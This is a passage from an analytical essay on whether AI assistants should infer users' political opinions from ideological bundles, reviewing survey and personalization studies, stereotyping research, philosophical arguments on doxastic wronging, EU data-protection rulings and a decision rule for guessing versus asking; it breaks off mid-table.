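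Much of that structure may not support the bundle assumption. The most similar participants probably often come from the same country, so part of the gain may reflect differences between countries. The known statements also covered the same 13 subject areas as the hidden ones, so a model could predict one religious belief from another. With 200 statements, GPT-4o's accuracy on religious values rose from 37% to 73%, but it stayed at 58% on economic values and rose only from 65% to 66% on political culture and regimes. Those last two areas are the closest to the running example, though GPT-4o is an old model and may have missed connections in them.

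One alternative is to use more detailed demographics. *DVMap* (2026) reports that Americans' answers vary widely on nearly half of the survey's questions, so it looks for combinations of demographic traits shared by people who mostly agree. This makes the groups more uniform, but a user who disagrees with her group is still assigned its opinion. Demographics do help when a model has no other information about a person. In Venkit and colleagues' study, they raised the share of answers that GPT-4o got exactly right from 20% to 35%.

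### Clusters that follow ideology

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest result in favor of grouping people. A value profile is a short written description of someone's values. One language model writes the profile from some of a person's past ratings, and another uses it to predict the rest. The researchers measured how much each kind of information improved predictions compared with knowing nothing about the person.

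On the large datasets, a person's own past ratings helped most. Profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings, and demographics usually added little. The exception was OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys, where political affiliation predicted answers so well that demographics were more useful than the profiles.

The researchers then replaced individual profiles with a few shared ones and assigned each person to the one that best predicted her known ratings. On OpinionQA, two shared profiles kept 51% of the useful information, and eight did about as well as individual profiles. The resulting groups largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the method used no political labels.

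This is weak support for sorting users into a few ideological types, because the 51% is a share of what the model could learn from a person's other answers, and surveys suggest that those answers leave most of the variation unexplained. If they accounted for a fifth of the differences between people, two clusters would account for only about a tenth. The success of eight clusters may also be due as much to weak profiles as to strong clusters, since the original ratings still predicted better than either.

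On other subjects, people grouped differently or barely grouped at all. Sorting people into two clusters kept 60% of the useful information about which chatbot conversations they found toxic. These clusters mainly separated people by their sensitivity to offensive language. Clustering kept much less of the information about how people judged hate speech. A grouping that works for one kind of question may therefore be useless for another, even with the same users.

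### Whether personal weights improve predictions

Bose and colleagues tested low-dimensional weights on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries chose between chatbot responses. Their method predicted 71% of new users' choices after about four examples from each user, compared with 61% for a model that treated everyone alike.

Those figures turned out to be unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response by punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the standard reward model that LoRe starts from.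 They report that correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the error had affected the published results.

Eldagla and colleagues then built a method that shows how much of the accuracy comes from personalization. It splits each user's weights in two:

*user's weights = average weights + personal deviation*

The researchers tested their method on 200 users from another dataset, Community Alignment, half of whom had made at least 225 choices. It predicted 67% of hidden choices, compared with 64% for the standard reward model. Setting every personal deviation to zero, which leaves one model for everybody, changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the gain came from what users had in common.

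For new users, personal weights were 1.2 points less accurate than the average weights after five choices. The difference shrank toward zero with more choices, but personal weights did not become more accurate than the average. On PRISM, deviations from the average weights did not reliably help either.

A method may find no differences between users because it is too weak to detect them, so the researchers tested it on data with known differences. With 60 artificial users who often wanted opposite things, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared set predicted 52%. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in the real PRISM data, the method's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong differences of the kind it is built to represent.

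Real people may differ in ways the model cannot represent, because it treats a personal deviation as a mixture of shared features, and the experiments on real data used at most 20 such features. Representing a conservative who likes one childcare program would require something closer to the exception in the worked example. Inconsistent choices could also explain the result, as could an underlying reward model that recorded the quality of a response but little about its politics. Eldagla and colleagues' tests do not separate these explanations, and the researchers note that the tests could have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences.

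Other methods learn a hidden description of each user instead of explicit weights. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that training can teach the model to ignore this description. The nominally personalized model then in effect scores responses the same way for everyone and overlooks minority preferences.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* argues that a system can learn the shared features only if its training users are sufficiently diverse. If nearly all of them held party-typical views, their economic and cultural opinions would be closely correlated, and training would not require the system to learn them as separate features. No choice of weights could then correctly describe a libertarian who joined later.

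### Profiles written in words

An advantage of a written profile is that the user can read it and object to it. How it affects the assumption that preferences come in bundles depends on who writes it and how much of it the assistant uses.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use a questionnaire that scores people on 19 basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement. For each request, a language model rates how relevant each value is (0, 0.5 or 1). The system multiplies this rating by the value's importance to the user and keeps the two values with the highest products. If security is fully relevant and has an importance of 0.8 to the user, the product is 0.8. If tradition matters more to her, at 1.2, but is only half relevant, the product is 0.6. An irrelevant value gets zero, however much she cares about it.

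The researchers tested this on dilemmas from a set of 1,501, using the profiles of 152 Americans. Responses written with the two values selected as relevant to the question matched people's priorities better than responses written with the complete profile, with demographics, or with no personalization. A relevance rule like this could keep the example user's remark about guns from affecting the answer to the childcare question.

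The study measured whether a response expressed a user's values, and deliberately did not try to predict her decisions. People with the same values can support different policies. Someone who values security may want the state to guarantee childcare, or may worry about the taxes her family would pay for it. The method also worked less well for some people than for others, and worked worst for values such as power and achievement.

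Other profile writers aim for coherence, which can reintroduce ideological bundles. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had 14 AI agents act as sociologists, each summarizing a person's World Values Survey answers on one subject as a set of logically consistent beliefs. A language model then read the summaries and filled in the same survey with 91% accuracy. That figure measures only how well the summaries preserved the answers they were based on, and even then accuracy on economic values was just 78%. A profile writer that looks for consistent beliefs may well leave out the fiscal conservative's support for generous unemployment benefits.

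In a harder test, Wang and colleagues hid a whole topic and predicted a person's views on it from their views on the others. Their profiles were 5.3% more accurate than a list of the person's individual statements. This is some evidence that a coherent summary helps a model predict views on one topic from views on others. But in Jiang and colleagues' test, giving GPT-4o a list of statements was less accurate than always choosing the most common answer, so a profile could be more accurate than a list and still be no better than that baseline.

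Better writing does not make up for lost detail. In Venkit and colleagues' study, a 1,500-word summary written by a model led to 38% accuracy, compared with 40% when GPT-4o used people's own answers about their personalities and lives.

### How many dimensions politics supports

Low-dimensional reward models use an idea from recommender systems, which predict that a viewer will like a film because people with similar tastes liked it. The idea works well for films, but political opinions have a different structure. Marble and Tyler compare the two by counting how many dimensions a model can use before its predictions of hidden answers get worse. Models of Netflix ratings can use 30 or 60 dimensions, while one dimension was best for the American public's political opinions.

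They tried every number of dimensions from 0 to 25 on the ANES survey. Accuracy on the answers used to fit the model kept improving as they added dimensions, but accuracy on withheld answers fell beyond the first dimension. With enough dimensions, overfitting can make a model do worse than one that uses no information about the individual.

Marble and Tyler suggest that parties sort policies into two competing packages, while the entertainment market is much more fragmented. A taste for slow Scandinavian crime dramas is unusual, but enough people share it for a system to learn what else they watch. The user in the running example may hold her exception on childcare just as firmly, but if the people who share it have little else in common, a system can't use their other opinions to predict hers.

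Part of the contrast could come from the amount of data, since the ANES has 28 questions and people can rate far more films than that. However, Marble and Tyler's procedure recovered the correct number of dimensions in simulated datasets about as large as theirs. Even so, a designer should not take "politics is one-dimensional" to mean that one score describes a voter, because that dimension only weakly constrains the public's views.

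### Testing the assumed structure

Developers can run the same kind of test on their own systems by starting with a model that ignores individual differences, adding one dimension at a time, and stopping when accuracy on held-out answers no longer improves. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) proposes a quicker way to choose the number of dimensions, based on how much of the variation in users' preferences each added dimension captures. That may give a good first estimate, but only testing on held-out answers shows whether an added dimension helps predict new ones.

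The test result also depends on which answers the developer hides. If the developer hides single answers at random, a model can predict a user's view on childcare subsidies from their view on childcare tax credits. To find out whether views on guns predict views on childcare, the developer has to hide everything the user said about childcare. Wang and colleagues hid whole subjects in this way.

Another check is to predict one person's choices using a randomly chosen stranger's weights. If these work as well as the person's own weights, the system has learned nothing specific to that person. Eldagla and colleagues found that artificial users' own weights were 40 points more accurate than a stranger's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

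Average accuracy can also hide poor predictions for users who don't fit the bundle assumption. Suppose that always predicting the most common answer is 62% accurate for every user. A personalized system is 75% accurate for the four-fifths of users with party-typical opinions and 40% accurate for the rest. Its average accuracy is higher, at 68%, but its predictions for one user in five are much worse than they would have been without personalization.

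Developers should therefore report results separately for users with unusual combinations of opinions. They have to identify these users from only the answers given to the model, for example by picking people who side with different parties on guns and taxes. Defining "unusual" by the hidden answers would instead select the people the model got wrong, which would guarantee a bad result.

Some researchers already look beyond average performance. *P-GenRM* (2026) calculates accuracy separately for each group of similar users and then averages the results, so that small groups count as much as large ones. Its method scored 65% on this measure, the highest of those it compared. *One Adapts to Any* puts extra emphasis in training on users whose preferences are hard to learn. Both approaches are useful, but users with unusual combinations of preferences may not resemble one another at all, so they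 may not form a group of similar users.

Simulated people can predict single choices accurately while losing nearly all the diversity of real people, so a developer who checks only accuracy can miss the problem. *The Persona Fidelity Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared simulated shoppers with about 268,000 real people who had written Amazon reviews. Simulated shoppers based on a real person's history ranked products with 72% to 85% accuracy, but on a map of preferences they covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real variety. Within a group, the similarity between simulated shoppers was 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for real ones. These are preferences about products, and political opinions may behave differently.

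Testing an exception term requires at least two answers from each user on the same topic, so that the system can use one answer on childcare, for example, to predict another, ideally from weeks later. If a dataset has only one answer per person on each topic, the exception term can't be learned, and the test will favor shared dimensions even when people hold firm exceptions.

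## Stereotyping: the harm of a wrong guess and the ethics of guessing

An assistant that always predicts the opinions in a bundle is wrong only about people who depart from that bundle. Suppose 1,000 users ask about the childcare measure, and the assistant assumes each of them takes the side that fits their ideology. By the earlier estimate for the average American, it will be right for about two in three of them, even if it knows everyone's ideology perfectly. The table compares its mistakes with those of an assistant that flips a coin.

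| | Users | Mistakes when predicting the bundle | Mistakes when flipping a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the bundle's position | 667 | 0 | 333 |
| Depart from it | 333 | 333 | 167 |
| Total | 1,000 | 333 | 500 |

The bundle rule makes 167 fewer mistakes in total but twice as many about people who depart from the bundle. Its overall accuracy of 67% combines 100% accuracy for people who fit the bundle with 0% for those who don't.

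The average also doesn't show whether the assistant misreads the same people every time. Suppose it guesses the opinions of 1,000 users on ten issues and is right 67% of the time on each. If the same 333 users depart from their bundle on every issue, all the wrong guesses are about them. If every user instead has an independent one-in-three chance of departing on each issue, only about 17 users get no wrong guesses, and about 213 get at least five.

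In the earlier model, the assistant's guesses are right 50% of the time for a user whose ideology is exactly in the center, which is no better than a coin flip. They are right 72% of the time for a user one standard deviation from the center and 88% of the time for a user two standard deviations away, so a committed partisan would find the assistant perceptive.

### Harms that don't require a mistake

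Suppose the user in the running example works nights and would favor the childcare measure. The assistant remembers that she opposes gun laws, so it leads with the cost to taxpayers and never mentions that the program covers evening care. She gets worse advice because the guess was wrong. A vegetarian who is recommended a steakhouse notices the mistake at once, but this user may not, since she can't see the answer she would otherwise have got.

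Leaving out considerations also harms users whose views the assistant has guessed correctly, as with perspective sycophancy, so all 1,000 users are exposed to this harm.

A correct guess can also reduce the user's privacy. If an answer begins "as a conservative", a colleague who sees her screen could learn something she never told anyone at work. If the label is wrong, the colleague would believe something false about her, which may be worse.

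Models can also assign political labels based on nonpolitical information. *The Personality Trap* gave five models the answers to a 24-question personality test and asked them to invent a matching person, including their politics, religion and sexual orientation. GPT-4o made 35% of these people progressive and 30% LGBTQ+. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score on "psychoticism", one of the test's scales, those shares rose to 98% and 94%. The same change raised GPT-3.5's progressive share only from 16% to 39%, and that model made almost everyone heterosexual both times. The two models inferred very different people from the same test, so at least one of them was relying on a stereotype.

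### How people exaggerate party differences

One might hope that users and developers would notice when an assistant exaggerates a bundle. But people exaggerate too. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked 1,000 Americans what share of each party's supporters belonged to groups associated with that party. Some of the results were:

| | Average estimate | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
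| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 32% | 6% |
| Democrats who belong to a union | 39% | 11% |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 38% | 2% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 42% | 34% |
| Republicans who live in the South | 40% | 36% |

Across eight such groups, people overestimated the share by an average of 342%. The average falls to 157% without the rich Republicans, whose share people overestimated by more than 1,600%.

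In a follow-up experiment, paying people for accurate answers did not change their answers, so they were probably not exaggerating to insult the other party. For seven of the eight groups, the people most interested in political news gave the least accurate answers. If the people who design and test assistants follow politics closely, they may be especially likely to find an exaggerated bundle plausible.

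Ahler and Sood measured beliefs about the social groups that make up a party, which differ from beliefs about its supporters' opinions, but in a separate California poll they found that the two were linked. Respondents estimated what share of a party's supporters took its usual side on an issue, and those with the most exaggerated picture of the party's membership gave estimates about 13 percentage points higher than those with the least exaggerated picture. Experiments suggest that beliefs about a party's makeup affect beliefs about its supporters' opinions, since partisans who learned the other party's true makeup then saw its supporters as less extreme.

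Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024), in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, asked participants to estimate partisans' opinions on abortion, border control or gun control by placing tokens for 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans on an 11-point scale. The real spread of opinion within each party was more than twice as wide as participants thought. They underestimated the variety in their own party almost as much as in the other one, so knowing fellow party members does not seem to prevent the mistake.

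Researchers disagree about whether people also misjudge the average partisan. Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues (2015) found in more than thirty years of national surveys that Americans consistently overestimate the gap between the two parties' attitudes. Dias and colleagues found no consistent exaggeration of the average, and suspect that the earlier result comes partly from asking respondents for a single number instead of a whole distribution. For personalization, it matters more that people underestimate the variety within each party, because someone can know exactly where the average Republican stands on guns and still guess badly about individual Republicans.

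### How models flatten groups

Language models make a similar mistake when they speak for a group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked four models to answer questions as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. They compared the models' answers with those of 3,200 people, some of whom answered as themselves and others as they imagined a member of another group would.

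For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what members wrote. This was most consistent for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. It applied the one fact it had about the person to a subject on which that fact has little bearing. An assistant makes the same kind of mistake if it relies on a remark about guns to infer someone's view of childcare.

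Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. Writers seldom state their own race or disability, so when a text names a group, an outsider may well have written it. In one experiment that supports this explanation, they gave the models a name common among Black Americans instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman", and the answers usually moved closer to what Black participants had written. The study didn't test the label "conservative", but it may have the same problem, since much of the text that uses it comes from people who aren't conservative.

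The models' answers also varied less than those of the groups' actual members. When their answers were summarized on a five-point scale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the points in 100 attempts. Raising the temperature did not solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. These tests date from 2023, but the newer models discussed earlier also produced too little variety within parties and demographic profiles.

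Giving a model more detail about a person doesn't necessarily prevent stereotyping. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared self-descriptions by 126 Americans with 1,512 personas that three models wrote from demographic facts. People of every race mostly wrote about work, family and how they spend their time. The models favored words such as "heritage" and "resilience" for minority personas, even when the prompt also included the person's job and relationship status.

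The models' descriptions were also more flattering. On a common measure of positive tone, Hispanic personas scored 0.81 and Hispanic people's own descriptions scored 0.48. A developer who checks only for hostile language would miss this kind of stereotype. A phrase that sounds complimentary, such as "As someone who values personal responsibility," can misdescribe a user as badly as an insult would.

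Developers also cannot assume that models reproduce the stereotypes people hold. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* compared five open models with 193 human annotators on stereotypes about 50 groups and found systematic differences.

### Pressure to conform

A wrong guess could also become true if the user changes her opinion to match it. An experiment by Groenendyk and colleagues suggests this could happen. After they reminded liberals and conservatives of their group's norms, participants' opinions moved toward those norms.

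An answer that mentions a user's ideology could act as such a reminder. If she then gives an opinion slightly closer to the norm, the assistant stores it, and her profile becomes more typical of her side. This gives the assistant more reason to mention her ideology in its next answer. Over many conversations, a small effect could add up, and the company would see its predictions become more accurate.

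Groenendyk and colleagues also found that people with the strongest ideological identity followed their group's norms 35 percentage points more often than people with the weakest. Only 5 of those points came from knowing the norms better, and the other 30 came from deliberately departing from them less often. This suggests that if an assistant strengthened a user's sense of being a conservative, she might give up some of her opinions, most likely those on which she had knowingly disagreed with other conservatives. This is a correlation, though, so disagreeing less may instead lead people to identify more strongly.

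The extension to assistants is untested, and several steps could fail. The survey participants gave their opinions shortly after thinking about the norms, so the effect may not last until the next conversation. Some users might resent the label and shift their opinions the other way. People may also care less about conforming when no other conservative can see what they type. *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in which people expected more judgment from their political peers than they would actually get, and tended to hide their changed views as a result. They could find it a relief to talk privately with an assistant, as long as it does not remind them what their side is supposed to think.

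Conservatives share no norm on childcare spending, so reminding them of their own expectations would push them in no particular direction. An assistant that tells the user "conservatives generally oppose measures like this" might create such a norm.

### Can a guess wrong someone?

The harms described so far all come from what an assistant writes, stores or reveals. Some philosophers argue that a belief about a person can itself wrong them, even if it is well supported and nobody acts on it. They call this doxastic wronging.

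In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, Basu describes a philosopher at a conference dinner. Another guest, Jim, mistakes him for a waiter and asks him for water, because the philosopher's skin color is common among the staff and rare among the guests. Jim can say that the evidence supported his belief. Basu thinks Jim should apologize for the belief as well as the request, because he looked at a colleague and saw only what the statistics predicted.

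Basu's example of Sherlock Holmes is closer to an assistant with a user profile. Holmes infers people's habits and histories from stains and calluses, usually correctly, and they resent it even when the conclusion is harmless. Basu thinks they resent it because Holmes treats people as objects to study, predict and manage. If so, accuracy doesn't excuse an assistant's guesses. But she also accepts that people sometimes invite others to predict them, and that predicting what a friend needs can be a way of caring for her. A user who turns on personalization has invited some predictions, but it is less clear whether those include predictions about her politics.

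Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, distinguishes doxastic wronging from moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations affect what it takes to justify a belief. In a common version of that view, a belief that could do serious moral harm needs more evidence than a trivial one. An assistant could then justifiably infer that a user likes spicy food from evidence too weak to justify inferring her politics.

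The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a statistical generalization. While we take that possibility seriously, she argues, we do not know that the generalization applies to that person, or even that it probably does.

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson is less critical of statistics. On his account, treating someone as an individual requires paying reasonable attention to the choices through which she has shaped her own life, and respecting her ability to make further choices. He thinks we can do this and still consider what is true of most people like her.

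In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre argue that beliefs alone cannot wrong anyone. They discuss a recovering alcoholic who comes home sober after a colleague spilled wine on his sleeve. His partner smells the wine and believes that he is drinking again. Many people think the partner wrongs him by believing this. One explanation, based on moral encroachment, is that the partner did not have enough evidence for so serious a belief.

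Enoch and Spectre reply by changing the case. Suppose the partner forms no definite belief but goes from 10% to 80% confident that he is drinking. He would still be hurt, for the same reason. But the smell of wine is evidence, and it is hard to see why the partner should not become more confident. The demand for more evidence explains why someone should not jump to a conclusion, but not why a reasonable change in confidence hurts.

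Enoch and Spectre think it would be hard for the partner to knowingly ignore the evidence out of moral duty. The partner would have to think something like "the evidence shows that he is drinking, but I refuse to believe it on moral grounds", which is barely coherent. They accept that people have duties about what they do before and after forming a belief, such as looking for more evidence, listening to an explanation, or not acting on a suspicion. In their view, failing in one of these duties is what wrongs the person.

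### Applying the arguments to the running example

These philosophers write about people, and it is disputed whether a language model has beliefs at all. Their arguments still apply to a company's decision about whether its product should draw conclusions about users.

Enoch and Spectre's argument matters most for the graded version of the bundle assumption. In the earlier invented table, the remark about guns lowered the probability that the user favors public childcare from 64% to 54%. If Enoch and Spectre are right, this adjustment wrongs nobody. Basu's Holmes example suggests that it might wrong the user, because even a careful estimate is a prediction about them. Replacing a label with a probability makes an assistant more accurate but doesn't answer Basu's objection.

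Refusing to adjust doesn't avoid generalizations either. An assistant that ignores the remark and starts from 64% treats the user as an average American adult, which is also a statistical inference about her. This is a good argument against the view that fairness requires an assistant to disregard all group statistics. But the harm of ignoring evidence depends on how strong the evidence is. In that table, "in favor" is the best guess with or without the remark, so ignoring the remark causes no extra mistakes. Ignoring her opinion on gun laws in general would be much harder to defend if she asked about a limit on magazine sizes.

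Enoch and Spectre break the waiter case into four statements, which can be adapted to the user:

1. Most people who oppose stricter gun laws also oppose public childcare.
2. A randomly chosen opponent of gun laws probably opposes it.
3. This user probably opposes it.
4. This user opposes it.

They see nothing wrong with believing the first two statements in their own case, if the evidence supports them. In the running example, the first is doubtful, since it is false in the table based on the 2025 poll. Even if it were true, the third would not follow, because the user is not a random opponent of gun laws. She asked for help weighing the measure, which suggests she may not have decided. The fourth, the strong version of the bundle assumption, presents a probability as a fact about her.

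On Eidelson's account, too, her request matters more than her remark. The remark was about a choice she had already made about guns. By asking for help, she is trying to make a choice about childcare, and an assistant that treats the outcome as settled takes that choice less seriously than she does. Enoch and Spectre would probably also object to an assistant slanting its answer because of a weak guess, since they accept that moral duties apply to actions. The different views therefore imply much the same about how the assistant should answer her.

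Basu disagrees with Enoch and Spectre about a guess that never affects an answer. Basu imagines a racist hermit who forms a demeaning belief about a stranger from a photograph in the trash. The belief happens to be true and the stranger will never learn of it, but Basu thinks the hermit still wrongs him. An assistant that silently stores "probably conservative" and never uses it resembles the hermit in some ways, though the label is not demeaning. Enoch and Spectre would look for another objection, such as the risk that someone will see the label or the company will use it later. That risk seems to me the better reason to object, because it would persuade even someone who thinks beliefs are harmless.

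### Inferring from an opinion instead of from race, age or place

The user chose her opinion on gun laws, unlike her race or age, and she can give reasons for it and change it. On Eidelson's account this difference matters, because a person's opinions are part of how she has shaped her life. The user also told the assistant this opinion herself, though not so that it could guess her view of childcare.

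The harm of a wrong guess also depends on history. Basu imagines someone at a Beyoncé concert who assumes a white man is on the staff because of the usual racial makeup of the audience and staff. She thinks this wrongs him, but less than a similar mistake wrongs a member of a marginalized group, who faces low expectations far more often. Being mistaken for a fiscal conservative seldom does that kind of damage, although political labels can be dangerous in some countries and workplaces.

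An assistant that infers a user's view on childcare from her view on guns puts her in a group and assumes she holds the views common in it, just as it would if it started from her age. Her view on guns may also stand in for demographic traits. American men and rural residents are more likely than others to oppose stricter gun laws. Even under a rule against using demographics, a model that has learned these associations could treat her view on guns as a sign of her sex or where she lives, and infer her other opinions from that.

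A stated opinion is a more respectful starting point than race or age, but this justifies using it only for what it shows. If a user volunteers an opinion about guns, it is good evidence of her views on guns and related questions. To guess her views on childcare, the assistant still relies on what other people think, and the fact that she volunteered the first opinion does not make that inference any stronger.

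### What European law says about inferred opinions

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits organizations from processing personal data "revealing" political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent for a specified purpose. A remark against stricter gun laws arguably reveals a political opinion directly. It is less clear whether the article also covers opinions that an assistant infers.

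In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly, through comparison or deduction. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of this information online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers could work out a person's sexual orientation. Article 9 also lists political opinions, so the same reasoning should apply to them.

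Later rulings extended this protection. In July 2023, the court held in a case about Meta (C-252/21) that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. A company therefore can't defend a political label by showing that it was wrong. In October 2024 (C-21/23), the court held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the medicines are for the customer.

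None of these rulings settles how strong an inference must be. If a remark about guns predicts a view on childcare only slightly better than chance, it arguably doesn't reveal that view. The label "conservative" in a user profile is a clearer case, because it states a political opinion outright.

The court has also ruled on a case in which Austria's postal service used social and demographic data to estimate which parties people were likely to favor. One man was offended by the party it had linked him with and sued for 1,000 euros, although the postal service had not passed the estimate on to anyone. In May 2023 (C-300/21), the court held that a GDPR violation does not by itself entitle a person to compensation. The person must show damage, but the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. The man's complaint resembles Basu's example of the hermit, except that he learned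 what had been guessed about him.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in an AI system or its training data despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The proposal did not limit Article 9 to data that reveal an opinion directly. The exception would also be a poor fit for an assistant that deliberately infers its users' politics.

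The American user in the running example would generally have less protection. California's main consumer privacy law, for instance, treats inferences about a person's attitudes as personal information, so users there can ask companies the law covers to disclose them. But its list of sensitive data includes religious and philosophical beliefs without mentioning political opinions.

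## When to infer, when to ask and when not to personalize

An assistant that doesn't know what a user thinks about childcare can act on a guess, ask her or write an answer that doesn't depend on her opinion. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how much harm a wrong guess would do and how much she would mind being asked.

### The decision threshold

Suppose that acting on a correct guess improves an answer by an amount *b*, and acting on a wrong one worsens it by *h*, compared with an answer that assumes nothing about the user's opinion. If the guess is right with probability *p*, the average result is:

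*gain from guessing = p × b − (1 − p) × h*

The gain is positive only if *p* is greater than *h* / (*b* + *h*). If a wrong guess does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is two-thirds.

Suppose the user in the running example asks which of 20 local campaigns she might like to volunteer for. Knowing her opinion of the childcare measure would help, and sending her to the wrong side would annoy her. The table applies the two-thirds threshold to the earlier estimates for the average American.

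| What the assistant knows | Chance of a correct guess | Average gain, as a multiple of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| One opinion on another issue | 56% | −0.3 |
| Four opinions on other issues | 60% | −0.2 |
| Her exact ideology | 67% | 0 |
| One direct answer about childcare | 77% | +0.3 |

Knowing four of her opinions is not enough to justify a guess, and even with perfect knowledge of her ideology, a guess would on average do only as much good as harm. Asking her directly is worthwhile if the burden on her is less than about 0.3*b*. That burden includes the interruption and perhaps some reluctance to tell a company what she thinks. If the assistant remembers her answer, she has to answer only once and may benefit several times.

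An assistant needs more confidence to act on a guess when a mistake would do more harm. For a podcast recommendation, a wrong guess may do no more harm than a correct one does good, so any guess more than 50% likely to be right is worthwhile. If a wrong guess does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the guess must be more than 80% likely to be right, and even a guess based on one of the user's earlier answers is not reliable enough. An assistant should therefore check with the user before sending a letter in her name.

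She originally asked for help weighing the measure. A slanted answer would not help her do that even if the guess behind it were correct, so *b* is zero and the threshold is 100%. Asking for her opinion would not help either, but asking whether she needs childcare in the evening could improve the answer.

The rule works only if the assistant's probabilities are accurate. An assistant that reports 75% confidence but is right 60% of the time will act on guesses that do more harm than good. Language models overestimate how strongly opinions correlate, so a model that relies on its own estimates will probably cross the threshold too often. Training on real answers can help. Sorensen and colleagues found that their models trained to predict people's ratings were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

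### What different kinds of evidence are worth

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a long interview is the best substitute for a direct question. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants also took the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received different information about each person and predicted survey answers it had not seen.

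The last column of the table is calculated from the study's figures, with the most common answer set at 0% and people's agreement with their own earlier answers set at 100%.

| Basis for the prediction | Exact matches | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics, including party and ideology | 60.4% | 5% |
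| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answer two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographics and party predicted people's answers hardly better than no information did, but the survey also covers subjects such as religion, family and work, where party may matter less. Sorensen and colleagues found party more useful for political questions. They also report that demographics combined with a written value profile generally predicted best, so party can serve as one piece of evidence among several.

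The interviews did much better, but they are weak evidence for the bundle assumption. Participants directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. That inference relies on a closely related fact, whereas inferring someone's views on childcare from their views on guns assumes that both follow from an ideology. Even with the interview and all the other survey answers, the model matched people's answers less often than their own earlier answers did.

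With more information, the simulated answers were also less correlated with each other, but still more so than the participants' real answers. The average correlation between two survey answers, ignoring its direction, was 0.12 among the participants, 0.36 in simulations based on demographics, and 0.21 in those based on interviews and surveys.

An assistant would not need the whole two hours. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But even 24 minutes of questions is a lot to ask of someone who wants help with one ballot measure. (Three of the researchers founded a company that sells simulations of this kind, after they had designed the study and collected the data.)

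### Why another study looks so much worse

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reached a far less favorable conclusion about digital twins, which are language models that receive detailed information about one person and answer as that person. The researchers built twins from people's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. Across people, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was about 0.20, and correlations were lower on political subjects.

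The same twins had an accuracy of 0.748 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. For example, predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629, and twins based only on demographics scored 0.746. Adding the 500 answers made almost no difference to accuracy, though it raised the correlation from about 0.15 to 0.20.

Dividing accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers can also make predictions look better. By that measure, the combined simulations in Park and colleagues' study score 92%, but always choosing the most common answer, which requires no information about the individual, scores 75%.

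A third difference is whether researchers calculate correlations across questions or across people. Peng and colleagues note that an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study correlated each person's answers with the simulated ones across questions. The invented example below shows why correlating across questions can give a much higher figure than correlating across people.

| Support on a five-point scale | First user | Second user | Prediction for both |
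|---|---|---|---|
| Road repairs | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Public childcare | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| A tax on bread | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

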